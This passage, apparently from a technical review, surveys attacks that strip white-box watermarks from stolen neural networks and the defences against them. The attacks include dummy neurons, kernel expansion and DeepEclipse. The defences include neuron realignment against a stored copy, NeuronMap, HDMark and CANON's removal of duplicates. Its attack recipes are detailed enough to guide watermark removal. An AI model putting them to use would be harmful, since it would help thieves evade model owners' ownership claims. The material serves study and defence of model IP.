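The last disguise, kernel expansion, surrounds each filter with zeros, for example turning a 3 × 3 grid into a 5 × 5 grid. The new positions multiply neighbouring pixels by zero, so the output stays the same as long as the thief also pads each edge of the input by one more pixel to preserve the output's size. Kernel expansion can also enlarge the averaged filter in an image model's first layer, from 27 entries to 75. Dummy neurons cannot do this because that layer always has three input channels.

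A border of zeros is easy to see and crop, so Yan and colleagues fill it with other values whose effects cancel out. They split every neuron in a layer into two copies with equal activations. In the next layer's filters, they give arbitrary values to the borders applied to one copy, and the same values with the opposite sign to the borders applied to the other.

These changes have to fit the rest of the architecture. With batch normalization, members of a group need the same normalization values, or their activations would differ. Layers that meet at a residual shortcut need dummy neurons in the same positions, and the dummy neurons in each branch of an Inception block must cancel out separately. Yan and colleagues treat group normalization like batch normalization, as a fixed adjustment to each channel. That is wrong, because adding a single dummy neuron would shift the mean and spread for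 the rest of its normalization group, so the thief would have to add whole groups.

### Results on nine schemes

The experiments use the same nine schemes, models and message as the group's work on reordering and rescaling. Task performance again did not change for any of the models. For example, the Wide ResNet with the mark of Uchida and colleagues stayed at 91.55% accuracy.

Yan and colleagues varied the attack strength (the proportion of dummy neurons) from 0 to 1 and trimmed the layers with Max-First before reading the message. In most cases, the rescaled error rate passed the 50% removal point with fewer than 5% dummy neurons. They report the following figures for individual schemes.

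| Scheme | Dummy neurons | Quoted result | Highest raw error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | clique, split | above 50% with under 5% added | 43.86% |
| RIGA | split | 76.04% | 42.74% |
| IPR-GAN | not specified | at most 55.86% of bits match | 41.96% |
| Greedy Residuals | clique | 57.57% | 43.77% |
| Lottery Verification | not specified | QR code unreadable with 1% added | 34.50% |
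| DeepSigns | split | 47.59% | 42.68% |
| IPR-IC | clique; split | 56.95%; 52.60% | 46.22% |
| DeepIPR | 50% added | 51.25% | 46.26% |
| Passport-Aware Normalization | split | 56.17% | 45.79% |

The paper does not say which of these rates are raw and which are rescaled, and whether the DeepSigns watermark passes depends on this. The message has 160 bits, and 47.59% of 160 is not a whole number. If 47.59% is a rescaled rate, the raw rate is 40.63%, which is exactly 65 wrong bits. The same conversion gives exactly 104 wrong bits for RIGA's 76.04%. So the DeepSigns figure is probably rescaled, and in that case the watermark narrowly passed, since an unrelated model would get 65 or fewer bits wrong only about 1% of the time. It would still fail under a strict rule like that of Yao and colleagues, which allows fewer than 12% of the bits to be wrong.

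For IPR-GAN, a match of at most 55.86% means an error rate of at least 44.14%, only slightly over the limit. Lottery Verification is harder to interpret because Yan and colleagues write that a large distortion remains after trimming, but also that the scheme stays robust once the size mismatch is fixed. They conclude that it would hold up better than the others if its designers handled the mismatch properly.

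*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, by a second group, repeats the attack on the same nine schemes and four network designs. Each of the three constructions, with 20% more channels, left between 37.5% and 61.7% of the bits correct and did not change the models' accuracy. The models were tested only on classifying handwritten digits, which is an easy task. The attack also shuffled and rescaled channels, so dummy neurons were not the only cause of the damage. DeepIPR gave the same 40.62% in every attacked run, which looks more like a fixed output than a random one. Still, the replication supports the main finding that an extractor run directly on the altered model produces output close to noise.

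Yan and colleagues also tried their attack on DeepJudge, a tool that measures how far apart two models are without embedding anything in them. Four of its six measures compare the outputs of hidden neurons, and a distance below a set limit indicates a copy. After trimming, zero neurons and cliques pushed all four distances over their limits, with one reaching 1,309.98 against a limit of 6.89. Splits left all four below their limits, at 0.03 to 1.61, so DeepJudge would still have recognized the stolen model. This is probably because the copies in a split have the original neuron's activation, so it doesn't matter much which copy survives the trimming. The paper presents these results as a general failure of DeepJudge, but the results for splits do not support that claim.

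### What the extra neurons cost

The conference slides describe the attack as having "almost no cost". That is fair for the thief's work, which is only drawing some random numbers and doing a little arithmetic. But the widened model is larger, so it uses more resources every time it runs. The paper gives no figures for model size or running time.

Two consecutive hidden layers have one weight (or one grid of weights) between them for each pair of neurons. If the thief widens every hidden layer by a fraction r, both layers in each pair grow by a factor of 1 + r, so the number of weights between them grows by (1 + r)². With 20% more neurons, this is 1.2² = 1.44, or 44% more weights, and the arithmetic needed to run these interior layers also increases by 44%. The first and last layers grow by only 20%, since the inputs and final outputs stay the same.

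At the strengths that mattered most in the experiments, the attack makes the model only slightly larger. Adding 5% more neurons means about 10% more interior weights, which a thief who has avoided the cost of training would probably accept. Adding 50%, as in the DeepIPR example, means 125% more. Kernel expansion also adds many weights, because a 5 × 5 grid has 25 weights where a 3 × 3 grid has 9. Combined with 20% more neurons, it makes the interior layers four times as large. The version with non-zero borders requires splitting every neuron in two, which would produce about eleven times as many interior weights if done throughout the network.

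Standard ResNet-18 layers have 64, 128, 256 or 512 channels, so a network with 77 channels in its early layers may also look suspicious. The thief could choose a more ordinary-looking width such as 96, but then r is 0.5 and the number of interior weights more than doubles.

An unusual width does not prove theft, because honest developers also enlarge trained networks. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses the Net2Net method to start larger language models from smaller ones, adding a little noise so that the copies are not quite identical. Duplicate neurons may therefore mean only that someone enlarged the model. They are a good reason to look more closely, but the owner still has to recover the message or find another link to the original.

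### DeepEclipse

Dummy neurons change the width of a layer. An attacker can also add whole layers. In a ReLU network, for instance, adding a layer whose weights pass every number on unchanged does not affect the output, because applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) points out that this does not work with sigmoid or tanh.

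*DeepEclipse*, which Pegoraro and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, adds a different kind of layer. It has a base version against a checker who only follows the owner's instructions, and an advanced version against one who inspects the model and tries to undo changes.

In a fully connected layer, where every neuron reads every input, the base attack replaces one matrix with two. Let A be the marked weight matrix, with n outputs. The thief picks a random matrix H with n rows, more than n columns and full rank. Such a matrix has a pseudo-inverse, H⁺ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹, and H H⁺ is the identity. The layer xA + b then becomes

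(xAH)H⁺ + b.

The thief stores AH as one layer and H⁺ as the next, with no activation function in between. Neither matrix has A's shape or values.

When the input to the toy network is (1, 1), the sums that go into the two ReLUs are 3 and 2. H might turn a pair (p, q) into (p, q, p + q), in this case (3, 2, 5). H⁺ turns (a, b, c) into (2a − b + c)/3 and (−a + 2b + c)/3, which brings (3, 2, 5) back to 3 and 2. The ReLUs receive the same values as before, so the output is still 8.

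H mixes all the sums together, so a column of AH need not correspond to any single neuron, whereas adding dummy neurons preserves the model's own neurons, either intact or as copies. Mixing is possible only because there is no ReLU between the two matrices. Sareen and colleagues describe the same freedom in networks without activation functions, and show how much of it disappears once an activation function separates the layers.

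In the base version, anyone can multiply the two matrices and get A back. To prevent this, the thief in the advanced version merges H⁺ into the next layer of the original model. If there was a ReLU between those layers, the merged model skips it, and the function changes. In the toy network, the input (1, −1) gives sums of −1 and 4. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the correct output is 2×0 + 4 = 4. Without the ReLU, the output is 2×(−1) + 4 = 2.

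For convolutional layers, the base version of DeepEclipse surrounds each filter with zeros, the kernel expansion that Yan and colleagues had already described. This leaves the function unchanged. The advanced version replaces the zeros with small random values, multiplies the whole layer by a constant and divides the next layer by it. Nothing cancels the effect of the random values, so the function again changes. To limit the damage, Pegoraro and colleagues first try to find the marked layers. They take the Fourier transform of each layer's weights and smooth it with a moving average. The smoothed transform fluctuated less in marked layers than in unmarked ones. If this test flags no layers, they attack the whole model.

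#### Tests and accuracy

Pegoraro and colleagues tested 13 schemes, none of which uses passports. The 2023 study's nine schemes include five of these. Pegoraro and colleagues tested eight schemes with the mark in a fully connected layer of a small network for handwritten digits, and ten with the mark in a convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Five schemes were tested in both settings. The table covers the convolutional tests, and "None" in the table means that the extractor could not run.

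| Scheme | Accuracy, original and base | Accuracy, advanced | Match before | Match, base | Match, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 91.9% | 89.8% | 99.9% | none | 41.3% |
| DeepMarks | 91.8% | 88.7% | 100% | none | 34.2% |
| Feng and Zhang | 91.4% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 43.1% | 35.7% |
| Guan and colleagues | 91.1% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 36.6% | 24.9% |
| DeepMark | 87.7% | 85.6% | 100% | 42.3% | 40.7% |
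| NeuNAC | 93.6% | 91.4% | 95.4% | none | 43.0% |
| Greedy Residuals | 93.3% | 93.1% | 100% | 49.6% | 47.9% |
| Lottery Verification | 93.7% | 92.8% | 100% | none | 31.3% |
| RIGA | 89.4% | 86.7% | 100% | none | none |
| DeepAttest | 92.3% | 90.7% | 100% | none | none |

The base attack preserves accuracy exactly, as expected from the algebra. The advanced attack lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points here, and by 0.2 to 2.7 points on the fully connected layers. A thief might accept that loss, but the advanced attack does not preserve the model's function.

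Two of the 13 schemes, NeuNAC and the scheme of Guan and colleagues, are odd targets because their marks are supposed to break when someone alters the model, to reveal tampering. If the match rates are shares of matching bits, some are too low to be random guesses. In the fully connected tests, one scheme fell to 19.1% after the base attack, so its owner could recover most of the message by flipping every bit.

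The advanced attack on convolutional layers seems easier to undo than one would expect from the table. It surrounds each original filter with noise and multiplies all the filters in a layer by the same constant, but otherwise leaves their values unchanged. An owner who knows that the filters were originally 3 × 3 can crop them. Even if the thief pads them unevenly, a 3 × 3 grid fits into a 5 × 5 grid in only nine positions, and the owner can try them all. With the right crop, the extractor of Uchida and colleagues would get the original averaged filter times a constant, and would return the original bits if that constant is positive. Pegoraro and colleagues report low match rates after a checker reshapes the filters to the expected size, so the checker presumably didn't crop them this way.

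Pegoraro and colleagues also compare running times. The marked ResNet-18 took 1.24 seconds to process its test images, compared with 1.31 after the base attack and 1.21 after the advanced one. The same network without a watermark took 1.09 seconds, and a watermark in the weights should not affect speed, so these differences are too small to mean much. The small digit network slowed from 0.56 to 0.68 seconds under the base attack and sped up to 0.51 under the advanced one. They attribute the faster times to a smaller H. But if H has fewer than n columns, H H⁺ cannot be the identity, which would be another source of error.

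Pegoraro and colleagues argue that their attack, DeepEclipse, is harder to expose than dummy neurons, which a checker could find by comparing the suspect model with the original. But the same comparison could also expose DeepEclipse. They acknowledge that someone who has A could try to work out H from AH, and for a full-rank A with at least as many inputs as outputs, this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Their answer is to insert more layers between AH and H⁺, which makes the model even larger.

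## Realigning neurons against a stored copy

An owner who has kept a copy of the marked model can often undo reordering, rescaling and sign flips before running the extractor. The owner matches each neuron in the copy to its counterpart in the suspect model, then restores the original order, scale and signs. The extractor stays the same, so this works with schemes already in use. It assumes one counterpart per neuron, so the owner must first remove any dummy neurons like those of Yan and colleagues.

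### Comparing neurons

After a shuffle, a neuron's position no longer identifies it, so the owner needs a description that moves with the neuron. This can be the neuron's incoming weights or its responses to a fixed set of inputs. Both are lists of numbers, and the owner compares every list from the reference model with every list from the suspect model.

Rescaling and sign flips alter these lists. Dividing a list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) removes a positive factor, and taking an absolute value removes the sign. This gives the absolute cosine similarity

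S(i, j) = |w_i · w′_j| / (‖w_i‖ ‖w′_j‖),

where w_i is the list for reference neuron i and w′_j the list for suspect neuron j. It equals 1 when the two lists differ only in scale and sign.

Suppose the thief swaps the toy network's two neurons and multiplies the incoming weights of the original first neuron by −4, using the batch normalization from earlier to absorb the sign. The extractor now reads (3, −1, −4, −8) and returns 11 instead of 01. The reference neuron (1, 2) has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.14 to (3, −1) and 1 to (−4, −8). For the reference neuron (3, −1), the two values are 1 and 0.14, so the owner swaps the neurons back. The ratio of the lengths gives the factor 4, and the signed cosine of −1 shows that the sign was flipped. After the owner divides the rescaled weights by −4, the extractor reads (1, 2, 3, −1) and returns 01 again.

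For a larger layer, the owner wants the one-to-one pairing π that maximizes the total similarity

S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + … + S(n, π(n)).

Matching each neuron in the stored copy to a different neuron in the suspect model, so that total similarity is as high as possible, is a linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, in a number of steps that grows as n³ for n neurons. A greedy method pairs the two most similar neurons, sets them aside and repeats, which mainly requires sorting n² similarities. It can miss the best matching when neurons resemble each other. Suppose stored neuron A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to suspect neurons 1 and 2, and stored neuron B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. The greedy method pairs A with 1, which leaves B with 2 at a similarity of only 0.1, while the best matching pairs A with 2 and B with 1, both at 0.8.

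The greedy method saves little computation in practice. With 512 neurons, n³ is about 134 million, but if each neuron has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each of 512 input channels, computing the similarities already takes 1.2 billion multiplications. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) uses cosine similarity and the Hungarian algorithm with the roles reversed. A developer shuffles neurons to stop others from merging the model with theirs, and the attacker restores the order by comparing the shuffled model with the pretrained one. An ordinary least-squares fit would not give a strict permutation, and its errors would build up across layers.

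### Starting at the first layer

If the thief has also shuffled and rescaled the previous layer, a neuron's incoming weights no longer correspond entry by entry to those of its stored copy, so the two can look unrelated.

The owner can avoid this by realigning one layer at a time, starting from the input. The input's order is fixed, so the first hidden layer's lists of incoming weights are directly comparable. After realigning that layer, the owner adjusts the next layer's input weights to match, which makes that layer's lists comparable too. If the suspect is an exact copy apart from these edits, each neuron and its stored counterpart have similarity 1 when their layer is compared. All other pairs have lower similarity, unless two neurons in a layer have identical or proportional incoming weights. Such neurons may still differ in their outgoing weights.

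Researchers who merge models face a harder version of this problem, because they usually start with two networks trained separately. Averaging the weights of two such networks rarely works unless their neurons correspond. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, match neurons by activations or by weights, and *Model Merging* (2026) still presents these as two natural approaches. For activation matching, let Z_A and Z_B hold one row of activations for each neuron in a layer. The best permutation P maximizes

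⟨P, Z_A Z_Bᵀ⟩,

the sum of the products of paired neurons' activations. Activations do not depend on the order of earlier layers, so each layer is a separate assignment problem.

Weight matching maximizes a sum over all layers of

⟨W_A, P W_B Qᵀ⟩,

where P is the layer's own permutation and Q is the previous layer's. Each permutation appears in two terms, which ties the layers together. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best joint solution is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Their algorithm visits the layers in random order and solves an assignment problem for one at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It usually takes between seconds and a few minutes.

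This hardness result does not apply to an exact copy, which the sweep from the input realigns, but a general-purpose method can still fail to recover the permutation. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, tested weight matching on randomly permuted copies of small networks, with 50 models in each of nine settings. In seven settings it sometimes failed to recover the exact permutation, although the failures they inspected had only a few misplaced neurons. Their own method, which adjusts all the permutations together, recovered every one. They suspect weight matching gets stuck because it optimizes one layer at a time. It also starts by comparing layers whose neighbours are still shuffled, which a sweep from the input avoids.

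### The method of Li, Wang and Zhu

At the signal-processing conference ICASSP in May 2022, Li and colleagues presented what they believe was the first defence against neuron permutation. They identify each neuron by its responses to specially made inputs, which give it a recognizable code.

1. Run the training images through the model and collect the outputs of all neurons in the marked layer. Divide these outputs by size into K equally large groups and take the mean of each. In the experiments K was 2 and the means were 0 and 2.5, so a neuron is either off or on.
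2. Give each neuron a code of T digits, using an error-correcting code so that the codes differ in many places. In the experiments T was 160.
3. Make one trigger input for each digit. With the weights frozen, adjust the input to minimize the sum of (y_n − c_n)² over all neurons, where y_n is neuron n's output and c_n is the value its code requires. This is the technique people use to make adversarial examples, inputs designed to mislead a network.
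4. To check a suspect model, run all the triggers, round each output to the nearer of 0 and 2.5, and match each neuron to the closest code.

A convolutional neuron produces an output at every position in the image, so the method reads the output at one fixed pixel. Li and colleagues also made more robust triggers by minimizing the same error over the original model and six altered copies, three fine-tuned and three pruned.

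To realign the neurons, the owner must store the triggers, the codes and the two output levels, as well as the watermark key and extractor. For 32 × 32 colour images, 160 triggers contain about half a million numbers, far fewer than the weights of a ResNet. Generating the triggers does not change the model. However, response matching recovers only the order of a layer's own neurons, so the owner also needs triggers for the previous layer in a scheme like that of Uchida and colleagues.

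Li and colleagues calculate that the codes can tolerate flips in up to 40% of their digits. This is too optimistic because their formula gives a necessary condition for such a code to exist, not a sufficient one. Among 64 binary codes of 160 digits, pairs can differ in at most about 81 places on average, so at least one pair must differ in 81 or fewer. Flipping 41 digits can then make one neuron's code closer to the other neuron's code than to its own stored copy. No choice of codes can therefore guarantee correct matching beyond 40 flips, or 25% of the digits.

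#### Results before and after alignment

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models on the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The two watermarked layers had 64 and 128 neurons. After the larger layer was randomly shuffled, the basic triggers returned 98.4% of its neurons to their original positions, and the more robust triggers returned 97.2%. About 2% of neurons always output zero, so no trigger can give them a distinct code, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

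Ordinary training images restored only 1.0% of the neurons, barely more than the 0.8% expected from guessing. This is odd, because an exact copy responds identically to any fixed input. Perhaps most neurons fell below the cut-off on most images, so rounding gave them nearly the same code.

The next table shows the percentage of ownership checks that succeeded on ResNet-18, averaged over the three collections. Each cell gives the result with basic triggers, then with more robust ones. Without alignment, every result was 0.0%.

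| Scheme | Shuffled | Fine-tuned and shuffled | Pruned and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 95.7 / 95.5 | 69.4 / 90.3 | 54.4 / 74.3 |
| Fan and colleagues | 95.1 / 95.1 | 74.3 / 75.2 | 67.9 / 76.5 |
| Greedy Residuals | 98.3 / 98.0 | 82.7 / 87.4 | 77.7 / 82.6 |
| MTLSign | 99.1 / 98.6 | 79.9 / 87.9 | 75.4 / 83.9 |

Alignment helps, but up to one check in twenty failed even after an exact shuffle, which is reversible. When the model was also fine-tuned, about a quarter of the checks failed for Fan and colleagues' scheme, even with the sturdier triggers. The results don't distinguish failures caused by misplaced neurons from those caused by fine-tuning or pruning damage to the watermark itself.

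Rescaling is a bigger problem, and the experiments did not include it. If the thief multiplies a neuron's output by 0.4, its "on" value falls from 2.5 to 1, which rounds to "off". Li and colleagues suggest normalizing the parameters first or using fewer output levels, but this example already uses two levels, which is the minimum.

### Later methods

Two members of the same group extended the method to positive rescaling. Li, Wang and Liew (2023), in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, call their system NeuronMap. The owner stores a set of triggers and the reference model's actual responses to them, without rounding. If y is a reference neuron's list of responses and y′ a suspect's, the best scale factor is

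β = (y′ · y)/(y · y),

and the remaining difference is ‖y′ − βy‖². A greedy search pairs the neurons with the smallest differences. The triggers can be training images, random inputs or specially made ones, and the owner sends them to the judge together with the responses.

The tests covered six networks, from a small digit classifier to the language model RoBERTa-Large, and five ownership verifiers. Each network had 20 marked models and 20 independent ones. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random marked model scores better than a random independent one. When the thief had altered both marked layers, AUC was between 0.40 and 0.59 for four of the verifiers and at most 0.05 for the fifth, which measures the raw distance between responses. Alignment raised AUC to 1.00 in every case.

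The owner can undo the attack using weights alone by realigning one layer at a time, starting from the input. *Find the Lady* does this with cosine similarity. In the NeuronMap paper, Li and colleagues argue that weights alone are not enough, because the thief changes both the rows and the columns of each weight matrix, but that is true only of a matrix in isolation. Realignment requires the owner to keep the whole reference model, or at least every layer up to the marked one.

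The same paper tested several simpler descriptions and found them inadequate. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights is fragile, since the smallest gap in one layer of a VGG-16 network was around 10⁻⁵. Ranking them by their responses to a single learned input placed only 10% correctly after 1% more training. Using one learned input per neuron was reliable but took more storage than the model. Weights work better because neurons with similar responses can still have very different weights. For one pair, the cosine similarity was 1 between activations but −0.02 between weights.

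Matching becomes harder once the thief changes the weights in ways that do not cancel out. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes the same limit for shuffled activations, where identical values are trivial to match but altered ones must stay closer to their true partners than to any other value. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to change the weights too little to prevent matching. In *Find the Lady*, every neuron in all nine networks was still identifiable after further training for up to 10% of the original training time. After the weights were rounded to 8 bits, every neuron was still identifiable in eight of the networks, as were 98.44% of the neurons in the ninth.

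Pruning is more worrying. After the researchers set 95% of one layer's weights to zero in YOLO-v5n, an object detector, they could restore only 51.8% of its neurons. The model's error rose from 48.7% to 51.1%, which a thief might accept. The researchers attribute this small increase to residual connections, which let information bypass the pruned layer, and report that YOLO behaved more like the other networks when they pruned the whole model.

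These experiments shuffled only one layer, so they don't show how errors accumulate over a full sweep, where a misplaced neuron disturbs every comparison in the next layer. The published algorithm can also match two reference neurons to the same suspect neuron, and it uses the signed cosine, so a sign flip would cause mismatches. Solving the assignment problem with absolute cosines fixes both faults.

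*HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) handles sign flips this way for a different kind of classifier. A hyperdimensional classifier turns each input into a list of 10,000 numbers and compares it with one stored list per class. The thief can reorder the positions and flip their signs throughout. The owner runs probe inputs through the original and suspect encoders and matches positions by absolute correlation. Realignment raised the share of successful checks from 0 to 100%, even after fine-tuning, for the classifier whose positions all varied with the input. In two others, about half the positions were constant and so indistinguishable. Realignment still restored 95% and 79% of checks, or 90% and 72% with fine-tuning. These checks succeeded because the watermark is spread over all positions and the matched ones contained enough of it.

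Some newer watermarks include realignment in the extractor. The extractor in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) restores the order of a language model's embedding weights by matching them to the original weights by cosine similarity, then reads the message.

### Could alignment manufacture a match?

The neurons in a 64-neuron layer can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 2²⁹⁶. A defendant could object that with so many orders to choose from, an owner can find a watermark in any model. Whether this objection is right depends on what the owner uses to choose the order.

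If the owner aligns neurons by picking whichever order best reproduces the message, the resulting match is worthless as evidence. In the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, with 64 input channels and a random secret matrix, an unrelated model returns a given 256-bit message with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each order. On average, about 2⁴⁰ orders (a trillion) would give a perfect match. Finding one could be very difficult, but a lenient threshold requires only a partial match, and freely choosing scales and signs makes the search easier still. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with attackers who deliberately use this freedom to hide a malicious payload in the order of a model's units.

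Aligning on weights or responses is much safer, because the algorithm uses neither the message nor the secret matrix, and it returns one order. But the reference model contains the watermark, so making an unrelated model resemble it could pull the reading towards the message. For a random secret matrix, if the two averaged filters have cosine similarity ρ after alignment, the expected bit error rate is roughly

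arccos(ρ)/π.

This is 50% when ρ = 0 and 43.6% when ρ = 0.2, which is already below the 43.86% limit that Yan and colleagues use for this scheme. The strict rule of Yao and colleagues would require ρ to be about 0.93. We don't know how large ρ typically is for unrelated models, but Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two separately trained ResNets so well that the loss did not rise along the straight line between their weights.

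The NeuronMap paper addresses this risk by defining the distance between two weight matrices as the smallest difference that remains after any reordering and positive rescaling. This distance can be very small for extremely sparse matrices, so heavily pruned networks need particular care. Li and colleagues expect confusion to be unlikely when the weights are more evenly distributed.

The owner can test for false matches by running the complete procedure on models that have the same architecture and task but were trained without access to the marked model. The owner aligns each one with the real reference model, extracts a message with the real key, and applies a threshold fixed in advance. The set should include models fine-tuned from the same public starting point as the owner's, since these can be similar without any theft. Trying wrong keys is not enough, because a wrong key has no connection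 to the reference model and would not reveal whether alignment biases the extracted message towards the true one.

NeuronMap rightly compares against independent models, but it uses only 20 per network. Even with no false matches among 20, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 models. Poursiami and colleagues ran 3,600 trials with the correct key on models without the watermark and accepted 0.06%, close to the rate expected by chance at their threshold. They do not say that they realigned those models first. The 2022 experiments of Li, Wang and Zhu include no unrelated models.

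A very close match between the weights may be better evidence of copying than the watermark message. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* certifies recovered weights that equal the reference up to neuron order and positive scale, and some fingerprinting methods compute p-values for matched language models. Neither shows which party had the model first. In Poursiami and colleagues' scheme, the owner timestamps a cryptographic hash of the key and identity before release. An owner who relies on realignment should commit to the reference model, the triggers and the matching procedure in the same way, because choosing any of them after seeing the suspect model would again let the owner search for a convenient match.

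## Removing dummy neurons before the check

Realignment needs one partner for each neuron, so if a thief has added neurons, the owner can try to delete them first. In the 2023 study's attacks, the added neurons leave zeros or duplicates that a program can search for.

### The defenders in the 2023 study

At the end of their paper on dummy neurons, Yan and colleagues consider three defenders, each of whom knows more than the last.

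The first defender knows that the model may contain dummy neurons, but not how the thief made them. This defender joins each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and looks for unusual lists. Yan and colleagues tried two standard methods. One sorts a layer's neurons into clusters and treats the abnormal cluster as the dummies, while the other flags neurons that lie far from the layer's usual pattern of variation. Zero neurons were the easiest for both methods to catch, and splits were the hardest because their weights follow the same distribution as the model's own. In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues put the accuracy at about 50% and count this as a failure. The paper charts only the share of dummy neurons caught, not how many real neurons were flagged by mistake. Such mistakes matter because deleting a real neuron damages the model, and a clustering method will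 divide a layer into clusters even if nobody has tampered with it.

The second defender knows exactly how the attack works but has no copy of the original model. Starting from the first hidden layer, this defender does the following in each layer.

1. Divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length, and group the neurons for which the result is the same.
2. Merge each group into one neuron with those normalized incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are the sum of the members' outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length that step 1 divided out.
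3. Delete the merged neuron if all its outgoing weights are zero.

Suppose the thief has split the toy network's first neuron and also added a clique:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, copy 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| First neuron, copy 2 | 1, 2 | −1 |
| Second neuron | 3, −1 | 1 |
| Clique, member 1 | 1, 1 | 5 |
| Clique, member 2 | 1, 1 | −5 |

The incoming weights of the two copies have length √5, so the merged neuron has outgoing weight 3√5 − √5 = 2√5, or about 4.47. The clique's outgoing weights sum to 5√2 − 5√2 = 0, so the defender deletes the clique. Two neurons remain, with incoming weights of about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.95, −0.32), and the output at (1, 1) is still 8.

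Working from the first layer onwards also defeats the thief's main disguise, in which the members of a group divide the same total weight differently among copies in the layer below. Once the defender has merged those copies, the members look alike again. (The pseudocode in the paper has a slip. It stores weights only from a group's second member onwards, so it would delete every neuron that has no duplicate. The written steps are correct.)

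In the experiments, this procedure removed all the dummy neurons but restored none of the watermarks. A watermark counts as removed when its rescaled error rate is above 50%, and the rates ranged from 51.79% for Greedy Residuals to 62.37% for IPR-GAN. Before rescaling, the nine rates were between about 38% and 53%.

Yan and colleagues attribute the errors to the lost scale, since the defender cannot know what the norm of each neuron's weight vector was before the thief rescaled it. That can't be the whole explanation, because IPR-GAN reads only signs, which positive factors never change, yet it had the highest error rate. The thief in these tests had also shuffled every widened layer, and the procedure does not restore the order. For the schemes that read only signs, the shuffle is the more likely cause.

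The third defender also has the original model and can compare it with the suspect model to recover the order and scale of the neurons. Yan and colleagues write in their introduction that only this defender can restore the watermark. They argue for this but did not measure this defender's error rates. Realignment experiments by other groups make the claim believable.

### Edits as linear maps

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, by Yanna Jiang, Guangsheng Yu and colleagues, takes up the second defender's problem with a program called CANON. (Its appendix says that the 2023 defenders differed in how much data they had. They actually differed in what they knew about the attack and the original model.)

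CANON represents each edit to a layer as a matrix M that acts on the layer's channels. If y is the list of activations before the edit and y′ the list after it, then

y = M y′.

The next layer multiplies y by its weights W. Since W y = W M y′, it gives the same result as before if its new weights are W M. In a convolutional layer, the same rule applies to the input channels, with each grid of weights treated as a unit. M is a permutation matrix for a shuffle, diagonal for a rescaling, and rectangular when neurons are added or removed.

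The toy network shows how this undoes both of the thief's edits at once. Let h1 and h2 be the activations of the two original neurons and g that of the clique. The widened layer produces (h1, h1, h2, g, g), and we want to reduce this to (h1, h2, g). The matrix is

1 0 0
1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1
0 0 1

The outgoing weights are W = (3, −1, 1, 5, −5), and W M = (2, 1, 0). The weights of the two copies sum to 2, the first neuron's original outgoing weight, so CANON merges the copies into one neuron. The clique's weights sum to 0, so the next layer does not depend on g and CANON drops both members. This leaves the original network.

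Rescaling changes the entries of M but not the outcome. If the thief multiplies the second copy's incoming weights by 4 and divides its outgoing weight by 4, the copy's activation becomes 4 h1 and the second row of M becomes (4, 0, 0). The sum is then 3 + 4 × (−0.25), which is still 2.

### Finding the duplicates

To build M, the owner must identify which neurons are copies of each other. The 2023 procedure compares weights, while CANON starts from activations and goes through the layers in order from the input.

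1. **Probe.** Run the suspect model on a fixed set of inputs, which can be synthetic or public. For each channel and each input, record one number, such as the average activation over the image. CANON takes the reading after batch normalization and ReLU, so that a scale factor hidden in the normalization shows up correctly.
2. **Sort by on/off pattern.** Write 1 for each probe that gives a positive number and 0 for the rest. Channels with the same string of bits go into the same bucket.
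3. **Test for proportionality.** Within a bucket, take the median ratio between two channels' readings, ignoring probes on which the activation is tiny. If one channel is this ratio times the other, within a small error, the two belong together.
4. **Drop or merge.** Multiply each member's outgoing weights by its ratio and add them up. If the sum is close to zero in every layer that reads these channels, drop the whole group. Otherwise keep one member and give it the summed weights.
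5. **Rewrite.** Replace W by W M in every layer that reads the channels.

Three probes are enough to separate the groups in the toy network:

| Neurons | Input (1, 1) | Input (2, −1) | Input (−1, 2) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the first neuron | 3 | 0 | 3 | 101 |
| Second neuron | 2 | 7 | 0 | 110 |
| Clique members | 2 | 1 | 1 | 111 |

The first probe, (1, 1), is not enough on its own. All five neurons are on at that input, and the second neuron has the same activation as the clique. A program that used only this probe could group the three together, add their outgoing weights to get 1, and keep a clique member in place of the real neuron. The output would then be correct at (1, 1) but wrong at most other inputs. CANON therefore requires a minimum number of usable probes before it accepts a ratio. It also checks that the incoming weights are proportional, which would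 expose this mistake.

Starting from activations helps because members of a clique or a split always have proportional activations, no matter how the thief has divided their incoming weights.

### Branches, additions and concatenations

In a plain stack of layers, each layer's output goes to exactly one other layer. In modern image networks, it can go to several, and an edit to the channels has to be correct everywhere they go. Jiang and colleagues call the layer that creates the channels the producer and the layers that receive them the consumers.

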